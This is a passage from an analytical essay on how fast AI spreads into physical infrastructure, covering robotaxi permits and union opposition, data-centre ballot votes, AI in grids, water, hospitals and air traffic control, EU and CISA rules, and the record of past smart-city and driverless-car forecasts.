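- In Massachusetts, the governor's office dropped a clause that would have legalised driverless ride-hailing in Boston and elsewhere. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, credits a union that represents more than 70,000 app-based drivers. In October drivers' unions testified against Waymo in Cambridge, across the river from Boston, as Petersen reported in *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo* (2026).
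- In Washington, a bill failed in committee in November amid questions about jobs and public safety, according to Collins (2026), in *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*.
- In Illinois, lawmakers were considering a pilot while Waymo's cars mapped Chicago. Shepherd (2026), in *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*, reports that ride-hailing drivers there were also worried about their jobs.

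Jobs come up in all of these disputes and privacy in hardly any, even though every robotaxi films the street continuously. Smart-city projects rarely met opposition over jobs, because technology such as sensors in bins threatened almost nobody's living. A forecaster who applied the five smart-city frictions to robotaxis would therefore have watched for the wrong objectors. Opposition from organised workers should matter wherever AI visibly replaces a large, local and unionised workforce, and much less where it helps a dozen engineers plan pipe repairs.

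Local refusal need not be permanent. Waymo, a sister company of Google, aims to carry its first passengers in Toronto in 2028, according to CleanTechnica. That would be eight years after Sidewalk Labs, another Google sister company, gave up there.

### Technology, rules and cars

The delays in Waymo's history have different main causes, though the division is rough.

| Delay | Main cause | Grounds |
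|---|---|---|
| No public driverless service until 2020 | Technology | Arizona welcomed tests from 2015, so permission was available years before the cars were ready |
| Small service in cities that were already open | Cars and cost, along with caution | Each car can carry only so many passengers a day |
| No service in New York, Boston, Washington or Chicago | Permission | The same cars already work elsewhere |
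| No freeway rides after November 2026 | Technology, enforced by a regulator | The cars kept entering construction zones |

Fleet supply is the cause that debates about AI most often leave out. If the nearly 4,000 recalled cars were roughly the whole fleet, half a million rides a week comes to about 18 per car per day. Each car also needs time to charge, be cleaned and wait for customers, so Waymo would need close to twice as many cars to double its rides, plus depots and chargers. Waymo can send a new AI model to every car overnight, but additional cars have to be built. Waymo does not publish what a car costs, but the sensors it considers indispensable are expensive.

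China offers a partial test of whether permission and car prices hold robotaxis back, because both are less of an obstacle there. Wuhan let Baidu, the Chinese internet company, charge for driverless rides from 2022, and the service continued when the city's taxi drivers protested in 2024. Baidu has put the price of its purpose-built robotaxi at under $30,000. Its Apollo Go service reached 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, about six months after Waymo. Friendlier officials and cheaper cars had brought Baidu roughly level with Waymo but not ahead of it, so neither permission nor car prices can have been the only obstacle. Low taxi fares in China may partly explain this, because a company saves less by replacing a driver who earns little.

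### Data centres

All of this AI, from chatbots to the training of driving software, runs in data centres, which are buildings full of computers that need a great deal of electricity. They too need local permission. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 local measures to restrict their construction, put to voters in 10 US states in November 2026. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of the 41, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

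Voters objected mainly to the effects of data centres on people living nearby, so even someone who uses a chatbot every day can vote against a data centre. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs and local control among voters' concerns, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution.

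Forty defeats in 41 votes is a poor estimate of national opinion. A measure usually gets onto a ballot because opponents have organised, so the places that voted were not a random sample. The United States also has more than 3,000 counties, and a developer who loses in one can try another.

Limits on electricity supply are harder to avoid than a single town's vote. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that a data centre can be running in two to three years, while a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. Waits for transformers and cables had roughly doubled in three years. The agency estimated that such constraints put about a fifth of planned projects at risk of delay.

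Data-centre construction still went ahead on a huge scale. By the agency's figures, the electricity used by the world's data centres grew by about 12 percent a year from 2017 to 2024, more than doubling over the period. Some developers avoided the queue for a grid connection. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened a very large data centre in Memphis after about four months' work. It ran much of the site on gas turbines it had brought in, but residents and environmental lawyers objected to the fumes.

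### One yes out of ten

Robotaxi services and data centres avoid most of the procurement and interoperability problems of an integrated smart-city project because one owner supplies the whole system. They differ in how much a refusal of local permission would set them back.

Suppose a developer has ten possible sites for a data centre and needs only one, and each town independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten refuse is about 11 percent, so the developer will probably build somewhere, even though most towns say no. The smart-city project in the earlier illustration needed all ten consents and had only a 35 percent chance of going ahead.

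A customer in Boston can use a data centre in Ohio but not a robotaxi in Phoenix. If New York refuses robotaxis, Waymo can keep growing nationally, but New Yorkers will have no driverless taxis. Waterworks and traffic lights also serve only the area where they are installed. Local refusals may therefore hardly slow the supply of AI but considerably slow its physical use in particular places.

The assumption that towns decide independently is weak, because a state can close many sites at once. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that the governor-elect of Texas had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. A moratorium in Texas would matter far more than 40 lost local votes.

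### Whether safety and money win in the end

Optimists reply that this kind of opposition is temporary. They argue that robotaxis prevent injuries, that people notice, and that companies as rich as Google's parent can afford to keep making the case until the law changes. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

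The safety half of this argument has been less persuasive than one might hope. Politicians in New York, Massachusetts and Washington could all read Waymo's figures and still said no. One reason may be that nobody can identify the people who were spared the 841 injury crashes that did not happen, so they cannot testify at a hearing, while taxi drivers who expect to lose their living know what is at stake and have a union. Safety may count for more in keeping permission than in winning it. Waymo kept its permission to drive on city streets in California after its freeway failures, and its crash record probably made that decision easier to defend.

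Spending may help companies win political approval. In the first half of 2026, an Uber-backed group spent $12.7 million on lobbying in New York, mostly on advertising, and won most of the changes to insurance law that Uber wanted. Waymo, which wanted lawmakers to approve driverless taxis, spent $1.1 million and lost, as Jefferson reports in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (2026). The governor had initially supported both companies' plans. But the campaigns differed in their aims as well as their budgets, since Uber was not asking lawmakers to approve a replacement for taxi drivers, and two campaigns are very few to generalise from. Tax breaks can also give opponents an issue to campaign on. In Texas, Ruddock notes, a sales-tax exemption for data centres is approaching a projected cost of $3.3 billion, and a campaigner there described rural voters who connected it with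 the closure of their schools.

New York may soon provide a better test of political spending. In September 2026 a Waymo-backed group that includes several well-known former officials began campaigning for driverless cars there on traffic-safety grounds, according to Jefferson's *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*. If Waymo now spends as heavily as Uber did and the unions still win, spending will look much less effective than it did for insurance law.

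## Deployed AI in power, water, hospitals and air traffic control

Robotaxi companies need lawmakers' permission but can leave the streets as they are. Power and water companies already have the right to run their pumps and switches, and few voters would notice an AI in the control room, but some of their equipment is decades old and may need upgrading before an AI can run it.

### Why old control equipment stays in service

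NIST puts the typical life of operational technology components at 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers. These long lives slow the spread of any technology that needs new equipment. If controllers last 15 years and owners replace an equal share each year, an AI that runs only on new controllers would take seven and a half years to reach half of them, even if every buyer chose it from the first day. An AI that only reads data from the old controllers avoids this delay.

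Safety approval adds to the delay. In 2008 Duke Energy applied to install a digital protection system, which shuts a reactor down in an emergency, at its Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina. The regulator approved the system two years later, and Duke installed it in one reactor at a time, during refuelling shutdowns from 2011 to 2013. Few waterworks face such strict rules, but an operator that changes one part may still have to retest everything connected to it, and a plant that supplies a city day and night has few chances to do that.

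Liability also gives managers a reason to keep old equipment. They will rarely be blamed for leaving a working controller in place, but if they replace it shortly before an accident, they will have to explain why.

Staff must also be able to take over when the computers fail. In December 2015 hackers remotely opened circuit breakers in Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI could erode such manual skills. An operator that wants to preserve them must keep training people to do work the AI normally does, which reduces the savings from using AI.

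### Four levels of use

AI does four kinds of work in these organisations, and mistakes become harder to catch as it gets closer to the equipment:

- **Office support:** the AI drafts or summarises documents, and a person can check them before anything happens.
- **Prediction:** it estimates something, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, and leaves the decision open.
- **Advice:** it recommends a particular action to the operator on duty.
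- **Direct control:** it acts on the equipment without a person approving each step.

The boundaries are blurred in practice. A demand forecast is close to direct control when a program uses it directly to start power stations, and so is advice that a tired operator always accepts.

According to CISA, the AI near the machinery is typically a predictive model trained on equipment data, while large language models typically run on business networks, perhaps with data exported from the plant. Operators therefore tend to keep the kind of AI that has improved most since 2022 furthest from their equipment. CISA also notes that AI may respond too slowly for real-time control. A delay matters much more in operating a circuit breaker than in planning maintenance.

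### Power grids

Grid operators adopted AI forecasting long before chatbots. By the late 1990s, more than 30 North American utilities were forecasting demand with a neural network from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body. Britain's grid operator now uses machine-learning forecasts from the non-profit Open Climate Fix to predict solar output. An operator can test a new forecast without changing any grid equipment. It can run the new forecast beside the old one for months, compare both with what happened, and switch back at once if the new one is worse.

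AI and other automation are also starting to speed up connection studies, the simulations that show whether a new solar farm or data centre would overload the grid. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, reported that software from Pearl Street Technologies took ten days to reproduce a first-phase study that had originally taken nearly two years. Some of those two years were probably spent waiting, and the software relies mainly on conventional optimisation. Even so, it saved the kind of engineering time that forecasters of rapid diffusion expect AI to save.

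The effect on the whole project is smaller. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from connection request to completion. If software cut two of those years, the developer would still need nearly three for permits, equipment and construction. Faster studies may help more than this estimate suggests, because most projects in the queue withdraw, and each withdrawal can force the operator to repeat the study for the projects behind it.

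Software with fixed rules has adjusted power station output every few seconds for decades. Software that forecasts and decides for itself is more often given direct control of large batteries, where bidding programs choose when to charge and sell. A bad choice usually loses the owner money without cutting off anybody's power.

### Water

Water engineers divide the life of a leak into the time before anyone knows about it, the time spent finding it and the time spent repairing it. The water lost is

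V = q × (t_aware + t_locate + t_repair),

where q is the rate of the leak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe leaks one litre a second, unnoticed for 90 days, and that a crew then takes five days to find the leak and ten to repair it. The company loses about 9.1 million litres. If an AI that listens to sensors on the pipes reduces the 90 days to ten, the loss falls to about 2.2 million litres, or by 76 percent. The saving is so large because not knowing about the leak caused most of the loss.

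But an AI that finds many more leaks also gives repair crews more work. If the backlog stretches each repair from 10 days to 40, the loss rises to about 4.8 million litres, which removes more than a third of the gain. Water companies in England and Wales already use acoustic sensors widely, and they still lose about a fifth of the water they supply, according to their regulator, Ofwat. Some of that loss reflects how many repairs they choose to pay for.

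Water pumps are one of the better examples of direct control. Since the early 2000s a few utilities, including those serving Wellington in New Zealand and the area east of San Francisco Bay, have let scheduling software start and stop pumps by itself so that they run when electricity is cheaper. Most of this software is mathematical optimisation and does not learn from data. It works within fixed limits on tank levels, and a full tank gives staff hours to notice a mistake. On a power grid they would have only seconds, so success with pumps is weak evidence of how soon AI could balance a grid.

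Many waterworks are too small to attempt any of this. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and roughly nine in ten serve 10,000 people or fewer. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency reported that more than 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic security requirements, and that some had never changed default passwords. But the systems that serve more than 10,000 people supply about four fifths of the population, so AI could help supply most Americans' water even if most waterworks didn't use it. Measures of AI adoption in business can differ in the same way, depending on whether they count firms or workers.

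### Hospitals

US government survey data show that 71 percent of American hospitals used predictive AI linked to their patient records in 2024, up from 66 percent a year earlier. Most got it from the company that already supplied their records software, so they could switch on a new feature and avoid much of the work of buying another supplier's product and connecting it to their systems.

Documentation tools, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes, spread even faster where a large organisation backed them. At the Permanente Medical Group in California, 7,260 doctors used them in about 2.6 million consultations over 63 weeks. The group estimated that the tools saved 15,791 hours of documentation, which is 22 seconds per consultation, or about two hours per doctor over the whole period. A forecaster who saw only the number of users would expect a much larger saving, though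 doctors may still value the tools because they can look at the patient instead of the screen.

Direct control is found mainly in devices with one narrow job. In 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration approved an insulin pump that automatically adjusts part of the dose based on glucose readings. Its manufacturer had to prove that one device was safe for one condition, which is much easier than proving that an AI can run a ward.

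### The Epic sepsis tool

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital records software, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model became a standard example of AI that performed well in testing but poorly in practice.

One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as information from the future leaking into the test. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at noon, and the patient's score jumps at 12:15. In a test on old records, the model would appear to have predicted the sepsis, even though the doctor had suspected it 15 minutes before the score jumped.

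Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) say in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the leak may have contributed to the failure, along with the use of non-clinical labels to decide who had sepsis and the model's limited ability to work in different hospitals.

Researchers usually grade such a model by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled independent results and found 0.65. The individual results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *External validation of the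 Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that, at the usual alert settings, the model caught only 33 percent of sepsis cases in one group of hospital patients, and only 12 percent of its alerts were correct.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which it had redesigned to address these criticisms and which each hospital could tune on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model at the same sites. The scores fell only slightly when the researchers counted just the predictions made before a doctor had ordered antibiotics or relevant tests, so the new model's accuracy doesn't depend only on what doctors already suspected.

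It still produces many false alarms. The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases. At the University of Michigan, the results work out roughly like this for every 1,000 visits:

| | Model raises an alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patient develops sepsis | 25 | 16 |
| Patient does not | 163 | 796 |

About one alert in eight is right. Much of the problem is that sepsis is rare, so even a small error rate among the 959 patients without it produces more alerts than the 41 patients with it. The model ranked patients best (by AUROC) at MetroHealth in Cleveland, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct there than at Oregon Health & Science University, where sepsis was more common. The score that corresponded to 60 percent also varied from 14 to 37 between sites, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's settings. Narayanan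 and Kapoor predicted this kind of slow, repeated local testing.

When the model correctly predicted sepsis, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of recognising it. An early warning could be valuable, but the research measured accuracy, not whether more patients survived.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. The old model had become a legacy system three years after its maker replaced it, even though switching required no work on physical infrastructure. Hospitals have to tune the new version, choose a threshold and change how nurses respond to alerts, which probably explains some of the delay. This history partly supports both theories of diffusion, since the model improved considerably within a few years but many hospitals did not adopt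 the new version.

### Air traffic control

Of the four sectors, air traffic control has the worst problem with outdated systems. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, reported on 138 systems used by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA had rated 51 of them unsustainable, often because spare parts or money were short, and another 54 potentially unsustainable. The auditors found that the FAA expected some replacements to take at least another ten years.

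Earlier replacements were slow too. The FAA planned to finish a new computer system for high-altitude traffic in 2010 but finished it in 2015, more than $300 million over budget. Air traffic could not stop while engineers looked for faults, so the old and new systems had to coexist.

In 2025 Congress provided $12.5 billion to speed up the modernisation of air traffic control, and the government aimed to finish by the end of 2028. Much of the work is replacing copper cables, radios and radars, where AI can help with planning but not with laying fibre. If the FAA meets that date, money and political priority will have done more than AI to shorten the delay. The need for modernisation was clear on 13 November 2026, when a malfunction in the FAA's network stopped departures across the country for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026,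 *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

Human controllers still keep aircraft apart, but the FAA uses AI for analysis. After a helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, the agency used machine learning to search incident reports for other airports with similar risks, and identified Las Vegas as one. It then changed procedures there and reported 30 percent fewer collision alerts in cockpits within three weeks. Three weeks is too short to rule out chance, but this was a sensible use of AI because it only had to help analysts find a pattern. AI that gives advice has spread more easily at airlines. Since 2021, Alaska Airlines' dispatchers have used software that suggests better routes, and they can ignore a poor suggestion.

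### What the rules ask of operators

In the United States and allied countries, the main joint guidance on AI in operational technology is voluntary. CISA and its partner agencies ask operators to confirm that AI suits the job better than established tools, test it away from live equipment, and keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. They also recommend sending data out of the plant to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent connection into the plant. They advise operators to use contracts that require suppliers to disclose any AI in their products and let the operator switch it off.

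The guidance gives a hypothetical example of AI used on a generator. The AI must warn of failures 30 days ahead and rarely raise false alarms, and the operator counts the project a success if downtime falls by 25 percent and maintenance costs fall by 15 percent. Few of the smart-city projects described earlier had such clear targets. The guidance is voluntary, although other safety laws may still apply. CISA also warns that AI may not meet existing safety certification standards, which could delay direct control by AI even without new laws.

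The European Union's AI Act will be binding, but most of it does not yet apply to control rooms. After an amendment published in July 2026, the rules for "high-risk" AI in critical infrastructure start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products. The rules were delayed partly because European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that would help companies show they comply. By October 2026 those bodies had published one standard.

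The European Commission's draft guidelines treat an infrastructure AI as high-risk only if it meets three conditions, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). It must be a safety component, meaning it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm. It must help run road traffic, digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The government must also have designated the operator as a critical entity. The guidelines are a non-binding draft with no timetable for adoption, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026).

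These conditions don't follow the four levels of use. An AI that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, and so is one that monitors water pressure, even if it controls nothing. Demand forecasting is not high-risk. In the European Commission's examples, neither is an AI that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage, because it is only one precaution among several. Software that switches pumps purely to save electricity might not be high-risk either, although it controls equipment directly.

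Once the rules apply, the operator of a high-risk system must assign trained people with the authority to oversee it, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The operator must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell affected workers about it. If the system appears dangerous, the operator must stop using it and inform the supplier and the authorities. A large utility already does most of this for other safety equipment, so the extra cost may be modest.

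Under the transition, a private operator that installs its AI before 2 December 2027 stays outside the rules unless the system's design changes significantly, while public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A private water company therefore has a reason to install AI early and then leave it unchanged, which could speed up adoption but produce a new generation of legacy systems.

### Pressure to patch

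AI also makes it riskier to leave old systems alone. It has become good at finding flaws in software, and attackers can learn from a published repair by comparing the program before and after it. According to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, Google reported in November 2026 that hackers were using AI for this.

Suppose attackers need two weeks to exploit a flaw after its patch is released. A plant that stops for maintenance once a year will install the patch after six months on average, and will be exposed for about five and a half months. With a stop every three months, the average exposure falls to about one month, but the plant must stop four times as often, and each stop carries some risk that the equipment won't restart properly.

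This may have happened at the US National Security Agency (NSA), whose internal network for classified messages went down on 17 November 2026. The NSA blamed routine maintenance. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some systems had failed to come back up after patching that followed an October alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use. AI had helped to find the flaws.

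The other outages that month are much weaker evidence. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the FAA all had serious failures within a week, but the government and the companies said that nothing linked them to one another or to a cyberattack. Microsoft blamed its outage partly on a hidden defect in a network fix and said that AI had not caused it. *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* (Whittaker, 2026) attributes the outages to decades of underinvestment and accumulated technical shortcuts, which would produce outages with or without AI.

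Still, former security officials have warned about the risk from hasty repairs, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is not quite as good at repairing flaws as at exploiting them. On the fast view, defences will improve nearly as fast as attacks. If Clayton is right about the NSA, defences can fail at the installation stage even when somebody has already written the repair.

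Operators who can't patch old equipment quickly could replace it sooner, especially if its maker no longer issues fixes. The new equipment would probably be easier to connect to AI. Operators could instead disconnect the old equipment from other networks, which is usually cheaper but makes its data harder for AI to use. Forced patching could therefore speed up AI adoption at a rich power company and slow it at a small waterworks.

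### Which levels have spread

The table lists examples of AI and related automation in use in each of the four sectors, but it does not show how common each one is.

| | Prediction | Advice | Direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Demand and solar forecasts | Fault warnings to operators | Battery charging and bidding |
| Water | Leak detection | Repair priorities | Pump schedules within fixed limits |
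| Hospitals | Patient risk scores | Sepsis alerts | Insulin pumps |
| Air traffic | Searches for accident risks | Route suggestions at airlines | None in separating aircraft |

AI for office support has spread fastest, as its use by Permanente doctors shows, and AI prediction is now routine in grid forecasting and in most American hospitals. The spread of AI that gives advice is more uneven. Advice is useful only if people act on it, and they may learn to ignore alerts when seven in eight are wrong.

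Direct control has advanced furthest where software manages one device or a few quantities within fixed limits, and where mistakes cost only money or leave time for correction. These systems are, in effect, single-purpose devices. Much of the software also predates modern AI, so its use is weak evidence that recent progress has brought AI into control rooms. An AI that ran a whole grid would have to satisfy every owner and regulator involved, as an integrated smart-city project does, and its operator would have much less time to catch a mistake.

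## The record of past forecasts and its use as a base rate

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AI will run whole power grids by the mid-2030s. But the target dates of many forecasts about smart cities and driverless cars have passed, and the share that came true could serve as a base rate for AI forecasts. This only works if the old forecasts were specific enough to be judged right or wrong, and many of the smart-city ones were not.

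### A market without fixed borders

In September 2011 Pike Research forecast that annual spending on smart-city technology would reach nearly $16 billion by 2020 (*Smart City Initiatives Can Improve Living Standards, Reduce Carbon Emissions*). Three years later the consultancy Frost & Sullivan put the 2020 market at $1.565 trillion, about 100 times as much, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Smart Cities market to reach $1.565 Tr by 2020* (2014). In 2020 the research firm IDC (2020) expected that year's spending to be nearly $124 billion. Measured against IDC's figure, Pike's forecast was too low by a factor of about eight and Frost & Sullivan's was too high by a factor of about 13.

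Most of the difference comes from what each firm counted. Frost & Sullivan's definition covers healthcare, buildings and "smart citizens". Pike was nearly right on a much narrower definition, since Gartner (2020) put the government market for the electronics and communications of connected devices at $14.7 billion that year. CompTIA's *Building Smarter Cities* illustrates the problem with a street light that contains a few dollars' worth of sensors. An analyst can count the sensors or the whole lamp, and neither choice is obviously wrong.

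The firms also changed their definitions between forecasts. IDC (2019) forecast spending of $95.8 billion for 2019. IDC then widened its scope to include places such as stadiums, campuses and ports. Its 2020 forecast implies that 2019 spending was about $104 billion, and at least some of that increase probably came from the wider scope.

MarketsandMarkets, which sells market reports, has published a longer series of estimates. RnRMarketResearch (2014) reports that the firm put the 2014 market at $655 billion, in an edition that counted industrial automation. By December the firm had cut its estimate for the same year to $411 billion, and it forecast $1,135 billion by 2019 (MarketsandMarkets' *Smart Cities Market Worth $1,134.84 Billion by 2019* (2014)). But according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Growing population drives global Smart Cities markets* (2020), the firm's figure for 2020 was also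 $411 billion. Either the market had not grown in six years or the firm had changed what it counted, in which case nobody can score the 2014 forecast.

City platforms, the software that links a city's systems, are the closest market category to what an integrated smart-city project buys. In 2020 MarketsandMarkets forecast that this market would reach $236 billion by 2025 (Digital Journal's *Smart City Platforms Market Growing at a CAGR 11.2%*). The firm's own estimate for 2025 was $24.5 billion, about a tenth of that (MarketsandMarkets' *Smart City Platforms Market worth $39.52 billion by 2030*). A change in how the market was defined may explain much of this gap too. These figures are better evidence about sellers of market forecasts than about cities.

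Forecasts of the number of devices are easier to check. In March 2010 the head of Ericsson, which makes phone networks, told Fortune (2010) that the world would have 50 billion connected devices by 2020. Cisco published the same figure a year later, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Internet of Fewer Things*. IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2020* (2020) counted 21.7 billion, including phones and computers, so the forecast was more than twice the actual number. Fortune (2013) reported that Cisco's chief executive said a single district half the size of Manhattan would have billions of sensors within ten years. In 2020 the whole world had about 12 billion connected things, excluding phones and computers.

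Some of these forecasts had little to do with city governments. Gartner (2015) predicted that the number of connected things in smart cities would grow from 1.1 billion to 9.7 billion by 2020, but that 81 percent of the 2020 total would be in homes and commercial buildings. It expected the number in all other categories, including transport, utilities and public services, only to triple.

### Cisco's city dashboard

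A seller's decision to leave a market is a better test of demand than a market report, because the seller gives up revenue. Cisco's Kinetic for Cities gathered data from devices such as light poles, traffic signals and bins into one dashboard. In 2016, a Cisco managing director argued for such integration, saying "You can't just have point-by-point solutions" (quoted in LIRNEasia's *Backing off from the grand smart city solutions*, 2016). The product became a high-profile initiative of Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, according to WRAL TechWire.

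In October 2020 Cisco (2020) announced that it would stop selling the cloud version the following April, and it later withdrew the enterprise version. A Cisco vice president told Smart Cities Dive that cities were buying solutions for specific uses, such as parking or smart intersections, instead of starting with a fully connected city. Months earlier, MarketsandMarkets had listed a "rising preference for platforms over standalone solutions" among the reasons it expected the platform market to grow.

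The pandemic is the main alternative to weak demand as an explanation, since it cut city budgets just as Cisco was deciding whether to keep the dashboard. Another Cisco executive told Vanian that cities had realised the dashboard was "not what they actually need", but he was vague about whether Cisco would have kept it without the pandemic. Cisco's lack of plans for a replacement suggests weak demand, because a company that expected buyers to return when their budgets recovered would probably have paused the product or prepared a successor.

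This is still one product from one company. Cisco wouldn't disclose how many customers the dashboard had. Its main business was shrinking, so it may have cut a product that another firm would have kept. India's command centres spread over the same years, but they had central government money, whereas Cisco had to persuade each city to spend its own.

Weak demand for the dashboard also doesn't fit neatly under any of the five frictions, because a city that buys a parking system but not the dashboard is able to complete a purchase. If AI follows the same pattern, vendors will sell many tools that each solve one problem and few systems that run everything.

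### Brooks's scorecard

Forecasts about driverless cars usually have dates and concern things anyone can see on the street. The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a chart of 20 such predictions executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks reports that none came true.

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published his own dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most use the form "no earlier than" a certain year, and some use "by" a certain year. For example, he predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) declared this prediction correct 18 months early, because Waymo would have had to expand from about ten cities to 50 in a single year. He is almost certainly right, since Waymo was in 15 metropolitan areas that November.

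Brooks's scoring method overstates his accuracy. A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event comes early, so someone who predicted "not before 2100" for every technology would have an excellent record by now. The method also hides large errors in the other direction. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of American car sales before 2027, and people accused him of pessimism. The share in 2025 was below 8.5 percent. The prediction counts as correct, but Brooks says he was much too optimistic.

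His clearest error on the pessimistic side was about the kind of taxi service Waymo now runs. In 2018 he wrote that no major American city would have driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the start of 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He doesn't count the prediction as a miss, because remote staff sometimes help the cars and the cars don't always stop where passengers ask. Both are real differences from what the companies had promised. But in July 2026 he agreed to count services with remote staff towards his 50-city prediction, where doing so didn't change the result. If he applied the same standard to the 2032 prediction, it would be a miss, or at least close to one.

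Brooks also admits he failed to foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. It had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later. SpaceX was its own customer for about half of those launches, so it could expand without waiting for other buyers to decide.

Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* proposes as a general rule that software typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass use, that hardware takes longer, and that reshaping an economy takes over 50 years. The Falcon 9 is an awkward case for this rule. Brooks's own examples, which include Linux and self-driving cars, fit it, but he chose them to illustrate it. His scorecard is better evidence because he made its predictions before he knew the results. It supports discounting executives' dates heavily and the technology itself somewhat less.

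### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts of AI's abilities, by contrast, have often been too low. In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected the best model to get 12.7 percent right by June 2022, but it got 50.3 percent. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong track records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that score in July 2025.

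A model can attempt a mathematics problem without a regulator's approval, so these forecasting errors are weak evidence of how fast AI will reach waterworks. But they undermine any forecast of slow diffusion that depends on current models being unreliable.

Solar power is a more serious counterexample because it is physical, needs permits and has to connect to old grids. The main scenario in the International Energy Agency's 2010 outlook put worldwide solar capacity at about 180 gigawatts in 2024. The world passed that level around 2015 and had roughly ten times as much by 2024. The agency reasonably stresses that its scenarios follow from stated policies and are not forecasts, but a reader who treats them as forecasts assumes that those policies won't change. Panels became about 90 percent cheaper during the 2010s, and governments and buyers changed their plans as prices fell. A forecaster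 who assumes that institutions won't change as AI gets cheaper and better could repeat the mistake.

### Reference-class forecasting

People who plan a project tend to study its details and imagine each step going roughly as intended. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended that planners also ask how similar projects had turned out. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, developed this advice into a method called reference-class forecasting. The planner picks a class of past projects, finds out how far each one missed its estimate, and uses those errors to adjust the new estimate.

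In 2004, consultants applied the method to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh with a base estimate of £255 million. Using the record of earlier rail projects, they estimated that the tram would need a budget of £357 million (40 percent more) for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million (57 percent more) for an 80 percent chance. The promoters had allowed £320 million including contingency, so on this record the project was more likely than not to go over budget.

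Flyvbjerg has since collected data on more than 16,000 projects. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5 percent met both their budgets and their schedules, and only 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits. The table gives his figures for cost overruns on some types of project, adjusted for inflation.

| Type of project | Average overrun | Share that overran by 50% or more |
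|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |
| Information technology | 73% | 18% |
| Rail | 39% | 28% |
| Wind power | 13% | 7% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |

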